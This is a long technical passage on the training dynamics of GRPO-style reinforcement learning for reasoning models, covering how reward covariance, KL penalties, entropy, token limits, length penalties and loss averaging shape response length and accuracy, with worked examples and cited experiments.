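With $\eta=0.1$, the share of responses containing a self-check rises from 62.5% to about 63.3%. The increase would be the same if every self-check were an empty phrase added after the model had found the answer. GRPO's standardised advantage raises the covariance to about 0.24 because it divides the reward differences by 0.33.

The rule gives a covariance of $p(1-p)$ for correctness itself, where $p$ is the chance of a correct response. This is positive for any problem the model solves only some of the time, so under exact reweighting, accuracy would keep rising as long as any groups contained both correct and incorrect responses. If accuracy truly levels off while such mixed groups remain, the cause must be something the rule leaves out, such as interference between problems or the KL penalty. Accuracy may also look flat on a chart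 because it is rising too slowly to see.

GRPO only approximates the rule, because it trains shared weights and so can't adjust the probability of each response separately, and because it samples only a few responses to each problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an ordinary gradient step also changes the probabilities of common responses more than those of rare ones, because the change scales with a response's current probability. They argue that this favours whichever correct solution was already most common.

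*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a version that is exact for any update. It replaces $\exp(\eta A)$ with $\omega$, the actual ratio of a response's probability after the update to its probability before. The average of $f$ then changes by $\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,f)$, provided that a given response always has the same value of $f$. This is the Price equation from biology, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so we can use the equation to account for a past change but not to forecast a run.

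Soubki and colleagues first trained a simulated policy that chose among 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. They gave some responses a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated, positively or negatively, with response quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect. Copying a suggestion that is often right helps a weak model get more answers correct, so the reward drove this change, although the researchers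 present it as a trait that spread without being a target of the reward. The simulation is a better demonstration of a side effect because the researchers knew that the trait in it did nothing.

A third experiment tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on grade-school word problems. Features that were initially more active in correct responses generally became more active, and those initially more active in incorrect responses generally became less active. Both groups levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training batches kept improving. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training may therefore not last.

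### Lasting correlations and chance

One group is poor evidence of a correlation. In the self-check example, three of the eight responses had no self-check. If self-checks had nothing to do with correctness, the single incorrect response would be one of those three 37.5% of the time, giving a covariance of +0.078. The other 62.5% of the time, it would contain a self-check, and the covariance would be −0.047. Weighted by these probabilities, the average covariance is zero.

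The total effect of a lasting correlation grows in proportion to the number of groups, while that of chance correlations typically grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each group like this one contributes an independent chance covariance with a standard deviation of 0.06. Over 10,000 groups, these will typically sum to about 6 in either direction, while a lasting average covariance of 0.01 will add up to 100. Over 100 groups, the two totals are much closer, at about 0.6 and 1.

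A weak but persistent correlation between a stylistic feature and reward can change a model's style substantially during a long plateau, and sampling noise alone can cause smaller shifts. Shifts caused by noise can last, because if a feature has no effect on reward and there is no KL penalty, nothing in the expected update returns it to its earlier level. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps distinguish these causes, since a lasting correlation should move the feature in the same direction each time.

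### What acts without reward differences

In a unanimous group, the GRPO objective reduces to its KL penalty. The penalty multiplies each token's gradient by

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

If the current policy gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, the bracket equals 1 and the penalty makes the token more likely. During a plateau, the penalty therefore tends to reverse earlier style changes that rewards no longer maintain. The penalty does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

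The penalty's strength varies greatly between recipes. For a token at half its reference probability, the penalty's multiplier is 0.04 with the setting from *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 with the setting from R1-Zero. In a group with seven correct responses out of eight, tokens in the correct responses have an advantage of 0.38, which is about 9 times the *DeepSeekMath* multiplier and 380 times the R1-Zero multiplier. R1-Zero's training also reset the penalty to zero each time the reference model was replaced.

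*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves and do little to improve it.

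An entropy bonus, like the one in the run on a single training problem, also acts on unanimous groups. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a plain entropy bonus made entropy fluctuate widely after about 175 steps. Compared with training without the bonus, test scores levelled off at around the same point, and responses were slightly longer in the middle and later parts of training.

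The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also change the model without a current reward signal. Momentum carries part of earlier updates forward, and weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, suggest that momentum and weight decay further weaken a model once its groups become unanimous, but they did not measure the effect. Without a KL penalty, bonus or weight decay, only the remaining momentum would change a model whose groups were all unanimous.

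Developers sometimes add a length penalty or a format reward. Responses in an all-correct group can then receive different rewards, and GRPO will directly favour the shorter or better-formatted ones.

### Entropy late in training

Entropy follows a covariance rule of its own. To a first approximation, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

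where $v$ ranges over the possible next tokens and $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in the score from which the model computes each token's probability. If training mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely, entropy falls. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked this approximation between successive saved versions of models that they had trained with six different objectives. It gave the correct direction of change in 42 of 44 cases.

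In many GRPO runs, entropy drops quickly at first and then keeps declining. *PAEC* reports that it was very low late in training, and *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that it declined continuously in runs where accuracy had stopped improving. Aphale and Liu found that it fell by 37% to 78% between steps 10 and 400 with no KL penalty, although they measured only the first token after the prompt and used the lowest value from five problems. But in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), entropy changed little once accuracy gains had slowed, and in the long *JustRL* run it had no lasting trend.

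Some researchers think falling entropy causes the plateau. When a model's responses become nearly identical, more groups are unanimous and the reward provides less information. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that GRPO made little progress after 100,000 training samples, while methods that preserved entropy did better. More entropy isn't always better, though, because with Clip-Cov, one of these methods, entropy grew out of control and performance fell after 300,000 samples. There is also no general theoretical reason for entropy to fall. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a first-order analysis without clipping predicts constant entropy when rewards are random.

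*No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues that relates performance $R$ to entropy $H$, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Performance $R$ reaches its maximum, $b-a$, when entropy is zero. Near that point, even a large percentage drop in entropy improves performance only slightly. For example, a 90% drop, from 0.02 to 0.002, raises $R$ by only about $0.018a$, which could easily look like a plateau.

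Yu and colleagues found no such consistent relation when they compared different training objectives. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but the three-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 61.0% on MATH500, against 63.8% for GRPO. Its pass@64 was much lower, at 85.6% against 93.0%, and it retained fewer distinct ways of solving problems. Each result comes from a single run, but they fit the idea that losing variety can reduce pass@1 much less than pass@64. Incorrect responses also generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so average entropy can fall just because fewer responses are wrong.

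Updates during a plateau are usually small. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* found that more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 per update. In a response several thousand tokens long, the rest could still include dozens of tokens. Small changes also add up when they go in the same direction. If the probability of starting a sentence with a certain word rose by 0.01 per update, a word that begins 20% of the model's sentences would begin 70% of them after 50 updates.

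## Does longer reasoning still earn reward?

The simplest explanation for growing responses is that longer reasoning solves more problems, because a model can use the extra tokens to try a second approach or recheck a calculation. Reward drives this kind of growth, so it should stop once additional tokens no longer produce more correct answers.

### R1-Zero's length curve

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the steady increase in the length of R1-Zero's responses was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". In DeepSeek's account, the extra length let the model reflect on its work and explore alternative solutions, which raised its scores in mathematics and coding. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, for example, an intermediate version of the model writes "wait" three times and goes back over its steps from the beginning.

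The curve alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since accuracy and length could rise together without one causing the other. A comparison run that kept responses at their early length would be a much better test.

The word "solely" is also too strong, since length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit. That jump is the run's best evidence for DeepSeek's view, because the model did better as soon as it could write more. But it is weak evidence about the growth early in training, when responses were only hundreds of tokens long, far below the limit.

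### Wrong answers are longer than right ones

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) found that correct responses were shorter on average than incorrect ones in four models, the opposite of what we might expect if longer reasoning solves more problems. The models' average response lengths on two mathematics benchmarks, in tokens, were as follows.

| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, incorrect | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect |
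|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

The first two are DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, and the other two normally write much shorter solutions. On MATH500, the smaller distilled model's incorrect responses were more than three times as long as its correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that gains in accuracy don't require longer responses, and they attribute the growth in length to how the loss treats wrong answers.

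But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and responses to hard problems tend to be longer and more often wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right, with correct responses of 1,100 tokens and incorrect ones of 900. It gets 30% of hard problems right, with correct responses of 11,000 tokens and incorrect ones of 9,000. Correct responses are longer on each kind of problem. But if half the problems are easy, correct responses average about 3,600 tokens overall and incorrect ones about 8,000.

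Comparing many responses to the same problem removes this difficulty effect. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023, a high-school competition, and from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model with extensive RLVR training, on AIME 2025. Longer responses were less accurate within individual problems as well as across each test. The researchers read responses of different lengths to the same problem and found that the long ones had usually gone wrong early, for example by choosing a bad approach or overanalysing the problem's assumptions.

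They also cut incorrect responses off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from each point. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% made the model substantially less accurate than starting again. The model did worse as the faulty opening got longer. All the openings came from failed responses, so the experiment overstates how much a typical opening lowers accuracy. But it suggests that many long responses are long because something has already gone wrong.

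### What the reward does with long responses

Under the covariance rule, the negative correlation between length and correctness pushes training toward shorter responses, whatever its cause. For example, if a group has five correct responses of 3,500 tokens and three incorrect ones of 11,500, reweighting them by raw reward with $\eta=0.1$ would reduce their average length from 6,500 tokens to about 6,315.

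This doesn't mean that persistence is useless. Imagine 100 attempts at one problem.

- 60 start well and reach the correct answer in 3,000 tokens.
- 20 start badly and stop after 3,000 tokens with a wrong answer.
- 20 start badly but continue to 10,000 tokens, and six of these recover.

Only 30% of the long responses are correct, compared with 75% of the short ones. But after a bad start, the model can get the answer right only by continuing. The same reweighting raises the chance of continuing after a bad start from 50% to 50.8%. It also makes good starts more common, which lowers the average length from 4,400 tokens to about 4,350. So the reward can make a model more likely to continue after a bad start while shortening its average response.

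The effect on length reverses if good starts are rare. Suppose only 10 of the 100 attempts start well, and the other 90 again divide equally between stopping and continuing. Then 18% of the short responses are correct, compared with 30% of the long ones, so the reward makes responses longer. Longer reasoning can therefore earn reward while a model usually starts badly, then stop earning it on the same problems once the model usually starts well. R1-Zero's responses may have grown longer for the reason DeepSeek gives early in training, and for other reasons later.

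To avoid long failures, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models to give up on an attempt and start again. A model that restarts receives a reward equal to its estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch, so restarting increases its expected reward only when the current attempt seems less likely to succeed. Restarts rose from 0.5% to over 30% of responses. With the same amount of generated text in training, the method produced more accurate models than DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. A model would therefore earn more reward by using some of its tokens for a new attempt instead of continuing a failing one.

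### The same model trained to different lengths

To learn how accurate a model would be if it generally wrote more or less, researchers need to compare copies of it that differ almost only in their training for length. Comparing responses from a single model can't show this. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, made such copies from three small models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base.

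All the mathematics runs used the same 17,000 or so problems, 16 responses per problem, a limit of 16,000 tokens and no KL penalty. The copies of each model trained for the same number of steps. The researchers used five training objectives. Two had no length penalty and differed only in how they averaged the loss over tokens. The other three favoured shorter correct responses, and the researchers varied how strongly they did so. One of them, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), uses the reward

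$$r=c-\beta L\max\left(a,\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the length of the response, $a$ is the model's current accuracy on the problem, $G$ is the group size and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty is therefore heaviest on problems that the model already solves reliably.

In many comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy peaked at a middle length on all four mathematics benchmarks and, when trained separately on code, on two programming benchmarks. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with ALP scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with responses of more than 12,000.

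The 5.2-point difference equals about one and a half of AIME's 30 problems. The higher score is also the best from several penalty strengths, so luck probably contributed to it. The stronger evidence for a peak is that it appears with different models, benchmarks and penalties.

There were exceptions. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly exceeded the best score from its ALP runs. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy rose with response length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the models with the longest responses had not reached the best length for problems this hard. The best length therefore seems to depend on difficulty, as in the example of good and bad starts.

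The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for the peak using the distilled DeepSeek model, and the peak remained in both tests. The first was that models with shorter responses do worse because they train on fewer tokens in the same number of steps. To check this, the researchers gave every run the same computing time, which allowed those models extra steps. The second was that long responses fail because they hit the 32,000-token limit in testing. Doubling that limit hardly changed the share of truncated responses, so most of those that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000.

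A preliminary experiment shows that response length can rise or fall under the same reward. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by generating responses to 512 problems at a time and using them for a series of updates on 32 problems each. Response length and test scores both began to fall. When they instead generated responses to 64 problems at a time and made one update per batch, length rose throughout and test scores stayed stable. They link the failure to a growing mismatch between the token probabilities that the generating and training programs calculated. Falling length can therefore be a symptom of unstable training rather than a sign of greater efficiency.

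### Better answers, more scatter

Nohara and colleagues then asked why accuracy stops rising with length. They sampled many responses to each problem and identified the most common final answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which that answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that do not give that answer.

Mode accuracy, which is how often a model's most common answer is correct, kept rising with response length even where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell. In most cases, leakage, the share of responses that differ from the most common answer, was lowest near the length with the best ordinary accuracy and higher on both sides. Models with short responses often had no dominant answer, while models with long responses usually had one but strayed from it more often.

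The two effects can cancel out in pass@1, which is

$$\text{pass@1}=m\,p+(1-m)\,q$$

where $m$ is mode accuracy. On problems where the most common answer is correct, $p$ is the average share of responses that give it. On the remaining problems, $q$ is the average share of correct responses. Suppose one model has $m=0.60$, $p=0.90$ and $q=0.10$. Another has $m=0.70$, $p=0.79$ and the same $q$. Both have a pass@1 of about 58%, but the second model's most common answer is correct on 10% more of the problems.

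A flat accuracy curve could hide an improvement of this kind, because majority voting over many responses would become more accurate while a single response would be no more reliable than before. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, majority voting raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7% at the end of its training. Plotting both measures during training would show whether majority-vote accuracy also levels off when single-response accuracy does.

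The scatter also preserves the training signal by making mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, more common. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 81% of groups of 16 answers will be mixed. If it solves the problem 79% of the time, about 98% will be.

The experiment compared separately trained models, so its results might not hold for a single model that gradually writes more. Mode leakage may also combine different failures. A response that reaches the wrong answer and one that never reaches an answer would probably both count as scatter, although the first is a reasoning error and the second may be endless repetition.

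Accuracy also changes little with length near the top of any smooth peak. If accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from its AIME 2024 peak along a parabola, reaching 19.5% at 12,000 tokens, moving 1,000 tokens from the best length would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and moving 2,000 tokens would lower it by about 0.7. Drops that small would be lost in the noise of an ordinary training chart. The reward would put little pressure on length in this range, so the form of the loss or even sampling noise could move length by thousands of tokens without a visible change in accuracy.

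### The token limit as a length penalty

A token limit acts as a length penalty even when the reward has no length term. Let $a$ be the accuracy of responses that finish, and let $c$ be the share that the limit cuts off. If truncated responses earn nothing, the average reward is

$$R=a(1-c)$$

Suppose longer reasoning raises $a$ from 60% to 63% but also raises $c$ from 5% to 12%. The reward falls from 0.570 to 0.554, even though the model is more accurate on the responses it finishes. Under a length limit, longer reasoning increases reward only if the proportional gain in accuracy exceeds the proportional loss in finished responses.

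The programming runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gave models an additional incentive to finish within the training limit of 4,096 tokens. The reward was the share of unit tests that the program passed, but a response with no code block received −0.25. A response that ran out of tokens before writing its code therefore scored −0.25, while a finished program that failed every test scored 0.

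Median response length fell under these conditions, possibly because responses had to finish within the limit, the researchers suggest. But they did not measure how many responses the limit cut off or how accurate the finished ones were, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better programming and how much from finishing in time.

Raising the length limit can show whether truncated responses would have earned reward. At least some of R1-Zero's seem to have needed the extra tokens. In tests by Nohara and colleagues, most responses that didn't finish within 32,000 tokens didn't finish within 64,000 either. A higher limit helps when a difficult problem needs more work, but not when the response keeps repeating itself.

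Some developers add a penalty for very long responses. The DAPO recipe includes one, called overlong reward shaping, which Nohara and colleagues switched off to test other length penalties separately. If a penalty starts some distance below the length limit, a correct response that finishes 100 tokens under the limit can lose reward, which would not happen with the limit alone. In the *JustRL* experiments, training with this kind of penalty plateaued at a lower accuracy, so some of the responses it discouraged may have been earning reward.

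### What happens when training penalises length

Adding a length penalty also tests whether the model needs long responses to earn its reward. If responses become much shorter and accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the extra length. If accuracy falls, some of the lost tokens were useful. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the original tokens did nothing, because the model may have learned to do the same reasoning in fewer words.

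Dai, Liu and Si (2025) ran a test of this kind with Qwen3-8B in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*. They trained the model with ordinary GRPO, with a length penalty, and with their own method, GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty to only part of each batch. Their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on AIME 2024 were as follows.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
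|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 2,370 | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 95.8% | 2,355 | 72.7% | 15,154 |
| Length penalty, before collapse | 95.4% | 1,323 | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Length penalty, after collapse | 94.6% | 250 | 32.1% | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 95.5% | 1,114 | 74.4% | 8,714 |

Before the collapse, the penalty had cut token use by about 45% across five benchmarks while average accuracy stayed at 81.9%, so nearly half the length was unnecessary on these tests. Accuracy began to decline after about 40 steps. By the end, the model was using 10% of its original tokens, and its average accuracy had dropped to 68.5%.

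The collapse hurt accuracy much more on AIME than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B used nearly 90% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On AIME, it lost more than half its correct answers. Most of the model's reasoning on easy problems had added almost nothing to its accuracy, but much of its reasoning on hard problems was necessary. An average over both kinds of problem would hide this difference.

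The way GRPO calculates advantages may help explain why a mild-looking penalty went so far. In this experiment, an incorrect response earned 0 and a correct one earned

$$r_i=1-\alpha s_i$$

where $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with length relative to the group's other correct responses. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct response always earned at least 0.8, so a short wrong answer could never earn more than a long correct one. But GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. If every response in the group is correct, this gives

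$$A_i=-\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

and $\alpha$ has cancelled out. A penalty of 0.2 and one of 0.002 would then have the same effect. Either one turns an all-correct group, which would otherwise provide no signal, into a source of full-sized updates that depend only on length. The more problems a model masters, the more of its training consists of making responses shorter.

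A long correct response can even receive a negative advantage in a mixed group. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct and earn about 0.9 on average, while the incorrect one earns 0. The group's mean is then about 0.84. A correct response two standard deviations longer than the average correct one earns 0.82, which is below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. On a hard problem, that response may contain reasoning needed to solve it.

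GRPO-λ limits this pressure by applying the penalty only to the 20% of groups in each batch with the highest share of correct responses. The other groups keep the ordinary reward for correctness. The model was still stable after 100 steps and averaged 83.4% accuracy with 53% of the original tokens.

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, found a similar collapse with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Their fixed penalty subtracted $\lambda L$ from the reward of every response, right or wrong. In a group with no correct responses, the shortest wrong answer therefore received the highest advantage. For about the first 100 steps, length fell with a small loss of accuracy, and then both dropped sharply.

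Their alternative adjusts the penalty after each step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(\text{acc}_t-\text{acc}_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_t$ is the current training accuracy, and $\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference accuracy of 62%, estimated from the original model. The penalty gets stronger when accuracy is above the reference and weaker when it is below. It started at 0.001 per token, so saving 1,000 tokens was worth as much as a correct answer. When $\eta$, which sets the speed of adjustment, was a tenth of its usual value, the penalty eased too slowly and the model collapsed anyway.

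At the usual setting, average response length on the training problems fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, while test accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. The penalty reached zero by about step 100 and stayed near zero, but responses did not return to their old length even though Su and Cardie kept training until step 420. If the extra tokens had still been earning much reward, ordinary training should have begun to restore them. However, small bursts of the penalty and the 8,192-token limit may have helped keep responses short. The limit also applied in testing, which would have made the original model's longer responses look worse.

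Correct and incorrect responses both became more than 55% shorter during this training, but incorrect ones were still about twice as long as correct ones, as they had been before. This ratio therefore gives little indication of how much shorter a model's responses could become.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, delay the length penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily, and then apply it only to correct responses that are considerably longer than the shortest correct one. On logic problems, the average response length over the run was 40% lower and performance was 14 points higher. On mathematics problems, responses were 33% shorter and performance held steady. The delay lets the model learn which kinds of reasoning work before training starts to shorten them.

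Training on only the shortest responses doesn't always make a model write less. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that generates 16 responses per problem and trains on the eight shortest. They expected length to fall, but both models they tested wrote longer responses than they did without length control, especially late in training. The researchers suspect that the filter removed many long wrong answers, so training didn't directly teach the model to avoid them.

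## How does averaging the loss over tokens change response length?

GRPO gives each response a single advantage, but the loss is summed over tokens, so the training program needs a rule for how much each token counts. It can average over the tokens of each response first, which is called length normalisation, or it can give every token the same weight regardless of the response's length. These rules can favour different lengths even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

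### One group under length normalisation

Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem. Two are correct, with 200 and 800 tokens, and two are wrong, with 400 and 1,600. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of +1/200 or +1/800 in the correct responses and −1/400 or −1/1,600 in the wrong ones, leaving out the factor of 1/4 that all of them share.

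| Response | Length in tokens | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.005 |
| Correct | 800 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | −0.000625 |

Training encourages each token of the short correct response four times as strongly as each token of the long correct one. It discourages each token of the long wrong response a quarter as strongly as each token of the short wrong one.

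These weights affect length at the points where a response can either stop or continue. Suppose the two wrong responses are identical for 399 tokens, then one ends and the other continues to 1,600. The update pushes down the ending token with a weight of 0.0025 and the continuing token with a weight of 0.000625. Because it discourages stopping four times as strongly, the model becomes more likely to continue. If the two correct responses split in the same way after 199 tokens, the update would encourage stopping four times as strongly as continuing. Without the division by length, the weights at each split would be equal and the update would favour neither choice.

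The long response's extra tokens make up for the smaller weight of each one in total, since its 1,600 small weights add up to −1, as do the short response's 400 larger ones. But most of the long response's weight falls on tokens after the split, where it has no direct effect on the choice between stopping and continuing.

Liu and colleagues derive the update that follows the gradient of the average reward, and it does not divide by response length. If the update does divide by length, its expected value is the same as if the four responses had earned scores of 0.005 (short correct), 0.00125 (long correct), −0.0025 (short wrong) and −0.000625 (long wrong). Under these scores, a short correct answer is best, and a long wrong answer is better than a short wrong one.

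Suppose the four responses start out equally likely and one update changes their probabilities in proportion to the weights, by +8%, +2%, −4% and −1%. The average correct response shrinks from 500 tokens to 491, and the average wrong one grows from 1,000 to 1,009. The overall average falls from 750 to about 741 because correct responses, which are shorter on average, are now more common. An update of similar size that ignored length, with +3.75% for both correct responses and −3.75% for both wrong ones, would also bring the overall average to about 741, but would leave the correct and wrong averages at 500 and 1,000. In this group, length normalisation widens the length gap between correct and wrong responses but barely affects the overall average, so a chart of mean length would not show the wider gap.

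### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It does not divide the loss by response length or the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the code, the loss is divided by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of the response length.

One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on questions from the MATH training set, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, response length rose along with reward. As the gains in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO.

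"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" reports a similar result for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy and response length rose together, which could be taken as a sign that long reasoning had emerged. Response length grew less under Dr. GRPO.

Because length also rose under Dr. GRPO, something other than length normalisation must have caused part of the increase. The later difference in length between the runs fits the bias well, especially for wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more influence to problems that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves, and responses to problems it hardly ever solves tend to be long. A third run that removed only the length division would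 show how much of the difference comes from each change.

The five training programs in which Liu and colleagues found an unstated division by response length all implement PPO, and some included it before GRPO existed. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks, so the divisor is constant.

Responses also grew in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero that used PPO. The code for both projects included length normalisation, so their results are not evidence that responses grow without it. PPO's discounted advantages may also have lengthened responses.

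The evidence that length normalisation affected R1-Zero itself is weaker. This bias should make wrong answers longer relative to correct ones, but Liu and colleagues' measurements on MATH problems show no clear sign of that. Correct and wrong responses both grew about eightfold from the base model to R1-Zero, and wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. DeepSeek's published formula also doesn't divide by length. The steady ratio doesn't rule out the bias, because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, and a tendency to continue that it learned on wrong answers could carry over to correct ones.

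### Training without the wrong answers

If length normalisation lengthens responses mainly by penalising long wrong answers lightly, leaving wrong answers out of training should stop the growth. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The paper compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One only raised the probability of the model's own correct responses, and the other also lowered the probability of its wrong ones.

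With GRPO and with the method that trained on both correct and wrong responses, wrong answers on test problems at first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers became slightly longer. When the model trained only on its correct responses, its correct answers stayed about the same length, and its wrong answers were of similar length. Samineni and colleagues conclude that responses grow mainly because training spreads one advantage evenly over all the tokens and scales the loss by length.

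The experiment shows that wrong answers play a large part in the growth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation, because leaving wrong answers out also removes everything else the model learns from them. The model trained only on correct responses also solved fewer of the test puzzles (53.6%, against 71.4% for GRPO), so the puzzles that GRPO's model still got wrong were probably harder on average, and harder puzzles may draw longer attempts. Length normalisation also doesn't explain why GRPO's correct answers grew longer, since it favours short correct answers.

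Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the division in an appendix to *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only its correct responses or only its wrong ones, first with standard GRPO and then with the unbiased version from Liu and colleagues. They tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy under the lower limit indirectly indicates how much a model depends on long responses.

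| Training responses | Loss function | AIME 2024 loss, in points | AMC 2023 loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | Standard GRPO | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Correct only | Standard GRPO | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Wrong only | Bias removed | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Correct only | Bias removed | 3.70 | 2.56 |

The lower token limit reduced accuracy more for the models trained on wrong responses, which suggests that they needed more tokens. Removing the length-normalisation bias reduced the difference in lost accuracy between the two kinds of training from 1.5 points to 1.2 on AIME and from about 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC, so roughly three quarters of it remained. If the loss of accuracy is a fair guide to length, length normalisation accounts for only a small part of the increase in length from training on wrong responses.

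Mu and colleagues used models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, while Liu and colleagues started from base models with short responses. The bias may matter more in such base models, whose typical response length is still far from stable.

### Giving every token the same weight

DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, averages the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each response first. In the example, the four responses have a total of 3,000 tokens, so each token has a weight of 1/3,000, positive or negative. If two wrong responses are identical until one stops and the other continues, the update now discourages both choices equally at that point.

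But 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens belong to wrong responses, so the wrong side has twice the total weight of the correct side. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this "sign-length coupling". For a group with $k$ correct responses out of $G$, and $N$ tokens in all, they show that the objective is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar L_+\bar\delta_+-\bar L_-\bar\delta_-\right)$$

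where $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses. $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms on each side, leaving out the advantage. If wrong responses are longer, the update gives more weight to making them less likely than to making correct responses more likely. Averaging within each response removes $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ from the formula, but it brings back the bias against tokens in long responses.

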